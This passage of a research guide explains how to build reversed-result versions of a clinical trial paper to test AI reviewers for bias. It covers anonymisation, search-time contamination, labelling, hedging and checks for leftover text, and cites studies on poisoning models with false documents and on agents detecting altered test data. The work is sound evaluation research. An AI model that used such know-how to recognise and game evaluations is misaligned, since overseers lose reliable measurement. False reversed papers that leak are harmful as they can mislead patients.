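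Removing the authors' names does not hide who they are. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave models only a paper's title and abstract and asked them to choose its authors from five plausible experts. The models could still identify authors, even though the papers were newer than their training data and could not have been memorized. Phrases such as "our earlier trial (Study B)" make identification easier, and the writer should remove them from both versions.

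The reference list can also identify a paper, since many papers cite Study B but perhaps only one cites the same 40 works. Keeping all the real references is the most honest way to describe earlier research, but it also leaves a good clue to the original. Citing only the few studies the argument needs weakens the clue.

The methods section is another clue, because its wording is supposed to stay the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web while answering test questions. The agents sometimes found the article that a question came from, or even the question with its answer. To detect matches with the question, Wang and colleagues measured

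overlap = length of the longest identical passage / length of the question.

If a question has 300 characters and a web page contains 240 of them in an unbroken run, the overlap is 0.8. A writer can check each paragraph of a reversed paper against the published original in the same way. Rewording the methods in both versions will reduce the overlap, but an agent can still search for the meaning. *AgentDoxx* (2026) mentions earlier work that linked 6 of 24 anonymous interviews with researchers to their published studies by matching descriptions of the projects.

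In Wang and colleagues' study, agents could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one old medical test. When an agent found an answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. An agent that finds the original of a reversed paper learns that the printed result is false, and it should object. The reversed paper then tests how well the agent searches rather than whether it judges evidence evenly.

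Preventing the agent from finding the original paper is better than logging its searches and discarding every run in which it found the paper. The agents that search hardest may also be the strictest reviewers, so discarding their runs would remove strict reviews from the reversed version and hide some of the bias. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments. For a reversed paper, this could mean a fixed collection of documents that includes Studies A and B but not the original or any later paper that reports its result.

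### Names, labels and storage

The writer should remove the authors' names partly to hide the original, but mainly because the reversed paper would otherwise credit them with a finding they never made. If the file gets out, it might lead patients to stop taking a helpful treatment, and the authors would have to explain that they had found the opposite. The writer should also remove the names of the hospital, journal and funder, and any statement of ethical approval from the real trial. References to other people's work can keep their names if the paper describes the work correctly.

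Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* shows how easily a false paper can spread. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two papers about it online in early 2024. The papers contained obvious jokes, and at least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". By April, several chatbots were describing the condition as real. Some scientists also cited the papers. A reversed trial would be harder to recognise as false than bixonimania, because it has a real drug, realistic numbers and no jokes.

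If a false paper gets into a model's training data, the model may learn its claims. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. At a high dose, the models chose the false answer to direct questions 95.8% to 100% of the time. The documents also influenced decisions in a game, though much less. Later training on the truth corrected the answers but not the decisions that depended on them. One reversed paper would do far less damage, but a public collection of hundreds, copied across sites, might have some effect.

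Every stored copy should have a label stating that the result is false, but a label alone may not keep a model that trains on the file from believing the result. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes an experiment in which each training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still made the models more likely to believe the false claims, although the warnings weakened the effect.

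The file therefore also needs a marker that helps developers exclude it from training. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters used for this purpose, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes one. As *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, canary strings work only if developers look for them and want to leave the data out. Keeping the papers off the public web, or publishing them only in an encrypted archive, does not depend on developers' cooperation.

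A label would ruin the test if the agent could see it. Researchers can store a labelled master copy, make an unlabelled copy when a run begins and delete that copy when the run ends. The agents' reviews need labels too, because a review that summarises the reversed trial repeats its false result, often without the methods and numbers that would let someone trace it back to the test.

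## Hedges, emphasis and words of surprise

Once the numbers, mechanism and citations fit the reversed result, the writer still has to check the tone. In the reversed version of the invented trial, 140 of the 200 patients on the supplement stayed free of delirium, compared with 8 in 10 on placebo. "At least 7 in 10 patients on the supplement stayed free of delirium" would be accurate, but "at least" makes the worse result sound like good news.

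### Wording that favours one result

The examples below are the kinds of sentence that a full write-up of the invented trial might contain.

| What the wording conveys | Original version | Problem after the reversal | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "The trial clearly shows an effect" | Few authors would be so sure of an unexpected harm | "The trial suggests an effect" |
| Expectation | "As predicted, the groups differed" | The authors had predicted a benefit | "The groups differed" |
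| Value | "The supplement was safe" | It seems to have caused delirium | The number of patients with each side effect |
| Scale | "Only 40 supplement patients had delirium" | "Only 60" plays down the harm | The number without "only" |
| A limitation | "Supplement patients were older, so the true benefit may be larger" | Their age may explain some of the harm | The same average age for both groups, in both versions |

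Words like "clearly" are boosters, the opposite of hedges.

Replacing "as predicted" with "surprisingly" would be accurate, but it would give readers of the reversed version a reason for doubt that readers of the original don't have. Deleting "as predicted" from both versions is better. Conjunctions can also depend on the result. "Although the supplement made some patients drowsy, it lowered their risk of delirium" contrasts a bad effect with a good one. In the reversed version both effects are bad, so "although" no longer makes sense.

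Reports of trials often contain words of value. *Linguistic spin in randomized controlled trials about age-related macular degeneration* (Veldhuis, Nuijts and colleagues, 2022) examined 96 trials of treatments for this eye disease and found wording that favoured the treatment in 61 of the abstracts and 90 of the main texts. About half of the discussion sections contained words that praised the treatment's benefits, such as "excellent". Veldhuis and colleagues asked experts for a database of such phrases, but none existed, so a writer has to find them by reading.

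Trial reports often use words of praise even for a treatment's side effects. Of the 65 trials in Najjar, McCarron and colleagues (2023), *Adverse Event Reporting in Randomized Clinical Trials for Multiple Myeloma*, 56 used words such as "tolerable", "manageable" or "safe". Najjar and colleagues found no association between these words and the rate of severe side effects, but only nine trials avoided the words, so they could have missed one. CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials, advises against "generally well tolerated", as *The Role of End-of-Life Issues in the Design and Reporting* of cancer trials notes. Following that advice in both versions of a paper removes wording that is likely to be left behind when the result is reversed.

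Limitations are harder to fix because they affect how good the evidence is. For example, a reader who objects to the supplement patients' greater age only in the reversed version is reasonable. Other limitations, such as the use of a single hospital, apply equally to both results.

Authors also tend to discuss the limitations that threaten their result. A drowsy patient can look delirious, so authors who found more delirium on a sleep supplement would probably mention that nurses might have confused the two, while authors who found less would have little reason to. The writer can add the point to both versions or, if the drowsiness figures are gone, leave it out of both.

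### Equal or adapted hedging

The evidence is equally strong in both versions of the invented trial, which is a good reason to keep the hedges "suggest" and "may" in its conclusion.

But identical hedges can sound different with a different result. "The supplement probably did harm" is a bolder statement than "The supplement probably worked", at least from people who gave the supplement to 200 patients in the hope of helping them. Such authors might well be more cautious about the harm:

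> These findings raise the possibility that the supplement increases the risk of delirium, but the result was unexpected and may be due to chance.

The authors might also be less cautious, because a possible harm can justify a warning before anyone has confirmed it. A writer who adapts the hedges therefore has to guess how the authors would have reacted to the reversed result.

When both versions are hedged equally, they state their results with the same confidence. If readers judge one version more strictly, the number of hedges cannot be the reason. They may still object that the reversed conclusion is overconfident, but that is not an objection to the methods.

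Adapting the hedging makes each version read more like a paper its authors would have written. The test can then show whether readers treat two realistic papers differently, but not whether the result or the hedging caused any difference. Readers of the adapted conclusion above also learn that the result may be due to chance, which could prompt them to look for flaws.

### The same trial in different words

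How much this matters depends on how strongly readers react to wording. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read an abstract with spin and 150 to read one rewritten without it. All the abstracts were of cancer trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome.

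On a scale from 0 to 10, the clinicians who read spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35) and the trial 0.59 points less rigorous (p = 0.034) than those who did not, although the trials were the same. Wording can therefore affect judgments of the methods, and a flipped-outcome test relies on those judgments to detect bias.

*Caught in the Web of Words* asked 22 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same questions about these abstracts. On average, spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment's benefit by 3.38 points, almost five times its effect on the clinicians' ratings. Even models that were good at detecting spin were susceptible. Prompting the models to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the effect to 1.14 points. Researchers could add such an instruction to a flipped-outcome test, but they would then be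 testing a reader who had been warned about spin.

These experiments changed more than tone. In one pair, the abstract with spin called a breast cancer treatment "as effective as" its rival, while the other called it "not more effective". The second abstract also added the death rates and another outcome, and left out a comparison that slightly favoured the treatment, so readers saw different evidence from the same trial. In a further 150 pairs, GPT-4o, rather than people, removed the spin, and the effect on the models' ratings was smaller, at 1.99 points. These abstracts came from other fields of medicine, so GPT-4o's editing may not be the only reason for the smaller effect.

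*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only how confident the papers sounded. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 machine-learning papers in a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the confident ones 0.8. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

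All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers, the cautious version higher for 6%, and the two equally for the rest. In a separate check on three of the models, adding hedges alone to the confident versions lowered their scores. However, the cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, which had only 1.5 per 1,000 words, so one extra "may" in a reversed conclusion would presumably matter much less.

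More caution can also raise a score. In Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, two AI reviewers rated paragraphs that other models had revised to answer a reviewer's likely concerns. Removing only the qualifications that the original text did not support lowered the overall ratings by 0.82 points out of 10, though some of the drop may reflect lost content. The two findings are compatible if AI reviewers dislike vague hedges but reward sentences that name a specific weakness. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

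Human reviewers of whole papers may care less about style. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, scored how strongly the abstracts of 8,485 conference submissions promoted their results. The scores had almost no correlation with the reviewers' ratings (−0.015). But the study compared different papers, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with matched versions of the same paper.

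Since extra caution can push scores either way, researchers cannot simply subtract a standard amount for it. They can measure its effect by writing each result with both light and heavy hedging. Suppose readers list the following average numbers of objections, which are invented:

| | Original result | Reversed result |
|---|---|---|
| Light hedging | 4 | 6 |
| Heavy hedging | 5 | 7 |

A test with adapted hedging might compare only the lightly hedged original with the heavily hedged reversal and find three extra objections. Testing both results at both levels of hedging might show that two of those objections come from the result and one from the hedging. This takes twice as many versions and runs, so researchers who can test only two versions should keep the hedging equal.

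### When a model does the rewriting

A writer who chooses equal hedging may lose it if a language model does the rewriting. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 sentences from scientific papers. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the source. Three models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two were roughly balanced. Hedged sentences were especially likely to become more certain. In paraphrasing and news writing combined, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of them.

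Belem and colleagues then told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. The average share of altered paraphrases fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but that does little to help a writer who has a single conclusion to reverse. A model judged the changes in certainty, and people often disagree about small ones, so some of the altered paraphrases would probably look fine to a human editor.

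Other evidence suggests that models write more boldly than people. Qiu and colleagues had a model write abstracts in the style of 30 personas, ranging from a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" to famous researchers. Two thirds of the personas produced stronger claims than the human authors had, and cautious personas were harder to create. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, although other changes in the field could have contributed.

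The risk is greater if an agent also researches the discussion section. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied claims that are more decisive than their sources support. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions and had a model score each claim from 1 (faithful) to 5. For every system on every set, at least 22% of claims scored 3 or more, and for Gemini Deep Research 85% to 93% did.

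Some of the agents' claims left out the conditions under which a finding held. In the invented paper, for example, an agent might turn a finding about surgical patients into one about patients in general. Other claims combined separate findings into a conclusion that no source had tested, or used phrases such as "definitively proves". Singha Roy and colleagues reduced the problem by giving agents the full text of their sources and telling them to match their claims to the evidence. For Claude Sonnet 5, doing both cut the share of claims scoring 3 or more from 61% to 25%, and doing only one was much less effective.

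Telling a model to check its claims can make it too cautious. Liao and colleagues gave models 77 paragraphs written before ChatGPT existed and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. In a similar test, two annotators compared its changes with the full papers. They found most of the retractions justified, but agreed that 36 of 60 qualifications added by three models were redundant.

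When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the models added almost no unsupported qualifications. The models added them again when asked for scientific accuracy, even though the prompt didn't mention review. A writer should therefore tell the model which sentences to reverse and which hedges to keep, without asking it to make the paper convincing to reviewers. Reversing a result takes more rewriting than polishing, so the writer should still check the hedges by hand.

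If a model has rewritten only the reversed version, that version will also differ from the original in other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, dealt with this problem in tests of reward models, which score the quality of a text. They asked GPT-4o to change whether film reviews began with a vowel. It also corrected spelling mistakes, which raised the scores and made the first letter seem to matter. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each new review to begin with a vowel or a consonant, whichever the original had. Comparing the two rewrites, which both had correct spelling, gave the right answer, an effect close to zero.

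For the invented trial, the model would reverse the paper and then reverse its own version back. Readers would see these two rewrites instead of the human original and one rewrite. This cancels out the effect of the model's habits only if they are the same in both directions. A model that always deletes "may" would cause no problem, but one that hedges harms more than benefits would still produce unequal versions. The second rewrite needs the same checks for leftovers as the first.

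Counting hedges and boosters in both versions will catch the obvious differences. Qiu and colleagues' method can catch subtler ones. A judge model compares an abstract with persona abstracts written from the same methods and results, and picks the one with the stronger claims each time. If a and b are the strengths of two abstracts, the first should win with probability

a / (a + b).

An abstract of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. In the study, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 88.4% of comparisons. A writer could score the original against personas that describe a benefit and the reversed version against the same personas describing a harm. Similar scores would suggest similar emphasis, unless the model had made all the personas more cautious about harm.

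### Rewriting the conclusion

The original conclusion of the invented trial is:

> These findings suggest that the supplement may protect surgical patients from delirium, although larger trials should confirm the benefit.

With equal hedging, the reversed conclusion could be:

> These findings suggest that the supplement may increase surgical patients' risk of delirium, although further research should confirm the result.

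"Suggest" and "may" stay because the evidence is equally strong. "Protect" no longer fits because it describes a benefit. "Increase the risk" describes the harm and is less alarming than a word like "endanger".

"Larger trials" becomes "further research" because an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers give the supplement to more patients just to confirm that it harms them. Researchers could instead study the records of people who already take it. "The benefit" becomes the neutral "the result". "Although" can stay because it introduces uncertainty that remains in both versions.

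The writer should then make the original equally neutral:

> These findings suggest that the supplement may reduce surgical patients' risk of delirium, although further research should confirm the result.

The two conclusions now differ only in "reduce" and "increase".

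## How readers notice what was left behind

A writer who has matched the two conclusions almost word for word may still have missed something elsewhere in the paper. Readers can notice that the paper contradicts itself, that its result conflicts with what they know about the world, or that someone has edited the text.

### Three routes to detection

Readers need no outside knowledge to find a contradiction. If the reversed trial reports more delirium on the supplement, but its discussion still mentions "the advantage visible by day four", anyone who reads both passages can see the contradiction.

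Readers can use what they already know to detect a reversed result, even in a perfectly consistent paper. A geriatrician who knows Study B will be surprised that the same supplement caused delirium, and one who remembers the real trial will know that the printed result is false.

Editing can leave traces in a text, whatever the text reports. If the new paragraph about sedation uses "randomized" and the rest of the paper uses "randomised", a reader may suspect that a second person wrote the paragraph. Data files can contain traces too. One agent discovered that a dataset had been swapped from the file name in a header.

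Only the contradiction is strictly a leftover, because the phrase "the advantage visible by day four" still fits the original result. The surprising result and the mismatched spelling are other kinds of clues that the paper was changed.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) contains a prompt that draws a similar line. It tells a model to flag a text if two parts are incompatible, if a statement contradicts an earlier one, or if the conclusion conflicts with the text's own premises or calculations, but not for a factual error alone. A writer could use this definition when asking a model to look for leftovers, so that the model ignores the surprising claim that a sleep supplement causes delirium. But the model would probably also miss milder leftovers, such as "only 60 patients", which have the wrong tone but contradict nothing.

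### Breaking the chain from method to finding

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviewers react when the parts of a paper stop supporting each other. In their account, a paper's method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are the paper's claimed contributions. A finding is sound only if all the conclusions under it are sound and together are enough to support it, and the same rule applies to each conclusion and its results. A result is sound if the method follows good practice and could plausibly have produced it.

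In the invented trial, the method is the comparison with placebo, the results are the delirium counts, the conclusion is that delirium was less common on the supplement, and the finding is that the supplement may protect surgical patients. The one-sentence reversal changed the results but not the finding, so the finding no longer followed from the results.

Dycke and Gurevych broke such chains on purpose in papers from AI conferences. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, first extracted each paper's chain and listed the passages where each element appeared. It then planned a flaw in the chain before touching the paper itself. There were three kinds:

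- To damage a finding, the model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed the direction of a cause or removed a condition.
- To damage a conclusion, it added a claim about a result that the experiments had never produced.
- To damage a result, it negated or weakened it, so that the conclusion no longer followed. In one paper, a score of 0.907 became 0.807.

Next, the model used its list of passages to insert the flaw into the text, tables and captions, but not the figures themselves. A second step checked whether the new version was flawed, plausible and minimally edited. If not, the model tried again with the paper's next most important finding. The flawed versions averaged 2.6 edits, about 86% of them in the running text.

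Someone reversing a paper could plan the edits in the same way. Dycke and Gurevych wanted to break one link, but the writer of a reversed paper has to change every result, conclusion and finding that depends on the change. The writer should also check the model's map of the paper by hand. When three researchers examined 139 extracted elements, they judged only 77% of them accurate, and in 12% of cases the model had pointed to the wrong passage. Dycke and Gurevych then changed the prompts to require exact quotations.

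The final collection had 931 altered versions of 133 papers. Of these, 391 were flawed and 540 had harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences, small language errors or a different layout. An AI reviewer may write a different review after any change at all, so the harmless versions were needed to test whether flaws changed the reviews more than harmless edits did.

The same three researchers checked a sample of 92 flawed versions. They judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. However, they often disagreed about whether soundness had suffered, with an agreement score of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disputed edits were as small as adding the word "significant".

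### No measurable reaction

Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 automatic reviewers. Most were language models given a short or detailed reviewing prompt, one was a system of cooperating agents, and two were models trained on real reviews. The researchers compared the reviews of each altered paper and its original by the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

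None of the 12 reacted significantly more to flaws than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. To rank the reviewers anyway, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

z = |average change after flaws − average change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits,

and averaged it over the three measures. The highest value was 0.126. They also simulated an ideal reviewer by taking existing reviews, adding a comment about the flaw and lowering the score. It reached 1.702, with significant effects on all three measures, so the method could detect a reviewer that consistently noticed the flaws.

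The real reviewers may still have noticed some flaws. Their reviews varied a lot even after harmless edits. Even the most consistent reviewer's reviews of the original and the harmlessly edited version shared only 57% of their combined statements. That much variation could easily hide an occasional comment about a flaw. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, are also old now, and Dycke and Gurevych removed appendices and cut papers that were too long for a model to read reliably.

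In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) reused 115 of the papers but scored reviews more simply, by whether they listed the planted error as a weakness. Their system, ProReviewer, keeps a log of claims and open questions as it reads, which it uses to decide which section to read next. It found 27% of the errors with a model of 8 billion parameters. The best competing system found 21% with a model about 50 times as large, and two older systems trained on reviews found 2% and 5%.

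In some of its failures, ProReviewer recorded the error in its log but left it out of its final review. An agent can therefore notice a leftover without mentioning it in its review. Researchers who want to know whether a reader saw something odd should ask directly once the review is finished.

### Contradictions in whole papers

Newer models find many more errors, but the prompt also matters a lot. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The blatant errors included an abstract that contradicted the body of the paper and a citation that reversed the cited study's conclusion. Careless revision after a result is reversed can easily produce both.

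Three of the models reviewed the papers with two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model found.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
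| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

These figures also count wrong equations and misquoted numbers, so they are not detection rates for leftovers alone. But they show that a leftover missed under one prompt might be found under another. The writer should therefore check the reversed paper with the long kind of prompt before a flipped-outcome test, even if the test will use the short kind.

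The prompt also determined whether agents used their tools. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.7, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the short prompt and wrote no programs to check the numbers. With detailed instructions it wrote 21 programs and found 61.0%. It could also have downloaded the cited papers, but never did. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues that always reads some of the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already been trained on the literature. An agent is thus more likely to miss a misdescribed Study B if looking it up is optional.

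On unaltered papers, a panel of models and automatic checks generally judged fewer than 10% of most systems' objections clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

A contradiction's position in the paper also affects whether anyone finds it. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions, one at a time, into versions of 257 AI conference papers. For each paper, a model mapped the connections between the claims and their evidence, methods and details. A contradiction's distance was the number of steps on this map from the altered statement to the nearest main claim. The team's own reviewing system, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and wrote four reviews per paper, found more than 70% of the contradictions that altered a main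 claim. Detection generally fell as the distance grew. A leftover in the conclusion of the invented paper is therefore more likely to be found than one in a note about side effects.

Some of the inserted contradictions also left traces of editing. In an audit of 50, people judged that 34% did not flow from the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Teo and colleagues note that this should make the contradictions easier to find. On a set of withdrawn papers with real errors, their system matched the stated reason for withdrawal in only 16% of cases, or 26% under a looser standard. Those papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, so the subject may contribute to the difference as well as the kind of error.

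Real errors are sometimes easier to find. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports on 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them in a single attempt, and Google's specialised tool found 89.7%.

Splitting a paper into smaller pieces may help readers notice leftovers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human expert had found 13 contradictions in papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one of the 13 when given the full papers. Given only the passages, figures or tables involved, GPT-5 found 12 and Gemini found 11. Whoever prepared those extracts already knew where the contradictions were. A writer looking for leftovers doesn't know where they are, but can put the main result next to each paragraph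 in turn and check that the two agree.

Figures need the same treatment. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collected 384 inconsistencies from 353 real machine-learning papers, and mismatches between a figure and the text were among the most common. An agent that receives only text cannot find these mismatches, so its failure to report one doesn't show how carefully it read. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) points out more generally that studies with planted errors rarely establish that anyone could find them. Its own benchmark has 145 errors, and the researchers verified that each one was detectable.

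### Comparing two versions side by side

Readers might also find errors that don't create contradictions. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark with planted errors, instructs the model making the changes to keep the paper internally consistent and the mistake realistic, so a reader has to notice that the reasoning is wrong.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, did something similar with experiments from published machine-learning papers, rewriting each as a proposal of about 1,000 words. A model then planned a flaw in the method and made a second copy containing it. For example, one method might get more tuning than its rival, or test data might leak into training. The median edit changed 2.0% of the text, and every edit changed less than 10%.

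Each pair had to pass several automatic checks. The flaw had to differ from what the paper's authors did, change the experiment someone would run, and be detectable without the original paper. The last check rejected pairs with unnatural prose, comments about the editing or other cues that revealed which copy had been altered. A writer could ask a model to run the same check on a reversed paper, although it would only catch cues that the model can detect.

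Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which left 1,858. Human experts' review of a sample suggests that about 86% of the pairs have a real and consequential flaw. The models saw each pair twice, once in each order, and had to choose the sounder design each time. Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

A reader who sees two nearly identical texts can look for the difference and decide which version is worse, but a reader who sees only one has to notice the problem unprompted and judge it against a general standard. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design separately, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. The fair comparison is with its accuracy when it saw both designs together, which was between 86% and 88% counting each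 order separately. Every model did worse when it scored the designs separately, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

On 896 difficult pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was. Readers in a flipped-outcome test get neither hint. They see one version and don't know that another exists.

The *Tampered ML* results cannot be converted into a detection rate for reversed papers, because its proposals had flawed methods and contained no results to reverse. A flawed design is worse than the original, so a reader can identify it by thinking about the method. The two versions of the invented trial have the same method, so a reader can tell them apart only through leftovers, editing traces or knowledge of what the supplement is likely to do.

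The models could still make some of these mistakes with reversed papers. In one case, a model claimed to remember the original paper, misquoted it and chose the flawed copy because it matched the false memory. A model that half remembers a drug trial could likewise mistake the reversed version for the original. Models also favoured designs that were more specific or followed common practice, even when the specific detail was the flaw. A reversed paper might therefore seem more trustworthy if its new mechanism is more detailed than the old one.

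### Coherent evidence against prior knowledge

A reader who notices a conflict with their prior knowledge can reject the paper or change their mind. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured how often seven language models did each. They first asked a model several times, without evidence, whether a claim was true. Then they gave the model false evidence, which GPT-4o had made from true evidence either by swapping key entities, such as names, or by changing the meaning more broadly.

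When DeepSeek-V3 had been consistently right from memory, it kept the right answer in 71.7% of cases after reading the false evidence. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, did so in only 30.0%. DeepSeek-V3 was easier to mislead when its earlier answers had varied, keeping the right answer only 44.1% of the time. Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern, keeping 50.6% of its consistent answers and 60.8% of its inconsistent ones. All of these models are now old.

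The rates combine swapped entities with rewritten meanings, so they cannot show whether models believe a coherent rewrite more readily than a crude alteration. They probably do, because a crude alteration can leave contradictions that raise doubt. Palta and colleagues also found that models rate a wrong answer as more plausible when it comes with a supporting argument. But a full rewrite makes more claims, and each could conflict with something the model knows.

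Researchers could test this on the invented trial by giving some agents the one-sentence reversal and others the fully rewritten version, with the same counts in both. Each agent would say what the trial found and how likely the result is to be true. If agents believed the full rewrite more often, the surrounding text would be the reason. If some agents given the one-sentence reversal reported that the supplement prevented delirium, they would have relied on the leftover text instead of the counts.

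### Asking a blind reader to guess

A writer can check a finished set of reversed papers by showing each pair to a reader who doesn't know which version is real and asking which one reports the opposite of the true result. Asking which version was edited is worse, because the writer may have reworded the original too.

A reader who cannot tell will be right about half the time. With 200 pairs, 95% of scores from pure guessing lie within

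50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 50% ± 6.9 percentage points,

or roughly 43% to 57%. With 50 pairs the margin is twice as wide. A score well below 43% is also a warning, since the reader can evidently tell the versions apart but takes the reversed one for the original.

The 200 pairs have to come from different papers, because one model asked 200 times about the invented trial would mostly repeat the same guess. If ten readers each judge the same 20 pairs, they make 200 guesses but will tend to agree on which pairs are easy. The margin of error could then be as wide as 22 points, the same as for 20 independent guesses.

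A score inside the margin does not prove that the versions are indistinguishable. A test with 200 pairs would detect a reader whose true accuracy is 60% nearly four times in five, but would detect one whose true accuracy is 55% only about one time in four.

For a flipped-outcome test on an AI agent, the blind reader should be the same model as the agent, because people and models found different BrainBench items difficult. It should have no search tool, and it should see each pair in both orders, because the models in *Tampered ML* often changed their answers when the order changed.

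This check is stricter than the real test, because the reader sees both versions and knows that one is false. Passing it is therefore reassuring, but even if a paper fails, an unsuspecting reader of one version might not notice anything.

All three routes can affect the result of the check, but the result doesn't show which one did. Asking readers for their reasons helps a little. In *Tampered ML*, when a model had chosen correctly in only one of the two orders, its reasoning in that order identified the planted flaw 85.5% of the time. But a reader of a reversed paper may mention a small contradiction even though the surprising result was what raised suspicion. Comparing other pairs of texts gives better evidence.

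| Texts in the pair | What a score above chance indicates |
|---|---|
| Original and reversed version | A contradiction, knowledge of the world or traces of editing |
| Untouched original and a reworded copy with the same result | Traces of editing |
| The shared background and methods, followed by one sentence with either the real or the reversed result | Knowledge of the world |

For the reworded copy, readers have to be asked which text someone has edited, since both report the real result. The last pair contains no discussion, captions or conclusion, so almost nothing could be left over in it. If readers scored 70% on that pair and 85% on the complete papers, leftovers or editing traces would probably explain some of the difference. But the 15 points would not measure their effect exactly, because a longer text also gives readers more to compare with what they know.

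### Hiding the results

The second check, which is a proposal, looks for leftovers more directly by asking a reader to infer the direction of the hidden result from the remaining text. The writer replaces every count, statistic and direct statement of the result with the same neutral marker and removes the figures. The reader then receives one passage at a time and answers "benefit", "harm" or "cannot tell".

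In a well-reversed paper, the answer should change only for passages that depend on the result. For the invented trial, the answers might be as follows.

| Passage | Original | Well-reversed version | Version with leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep may be one cause of delirium | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| Comparison with Study B, which found a benefit | Benefit ("agrees with") | Harm ("conflicts with") | Benefit ("agrees with") |
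| Call for further research | Benefit ("confirm the benefit") | Cannot tell ("confirm the result") | Benefit ("confirm the benefit") |

Reading one passage at a time shows the writer where the leftover is, which the blind guess does not. It also keeps a clear statement in one paragraph from hiding a leftover in another. The study on microbes and cancer suggests that models work better with short extracts, although those models had to compare passages, which is a different task.

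The check can separate leftovers from most traces of editing. A clumsy sentence or a change from "randomised" to "randomized" may show that someone edited the paper, but it gives no hint of whether the supplement helped.

It is harder to tell whether a reader's answer comes from a leftover or from general knowledge. Readers will probably answer "benefit" for the sentence about poor sleep because they know what a sleep supplement is for, but that sentence is not a leftover, since it does not depend on the result. The writer should therefore look for passages that depend on the result but still get the original answer, rather than try to make every answer "harm". Calling the supplement "compound K" and hiding its purpose would help, but readers could then no longer judge passages about sleep.

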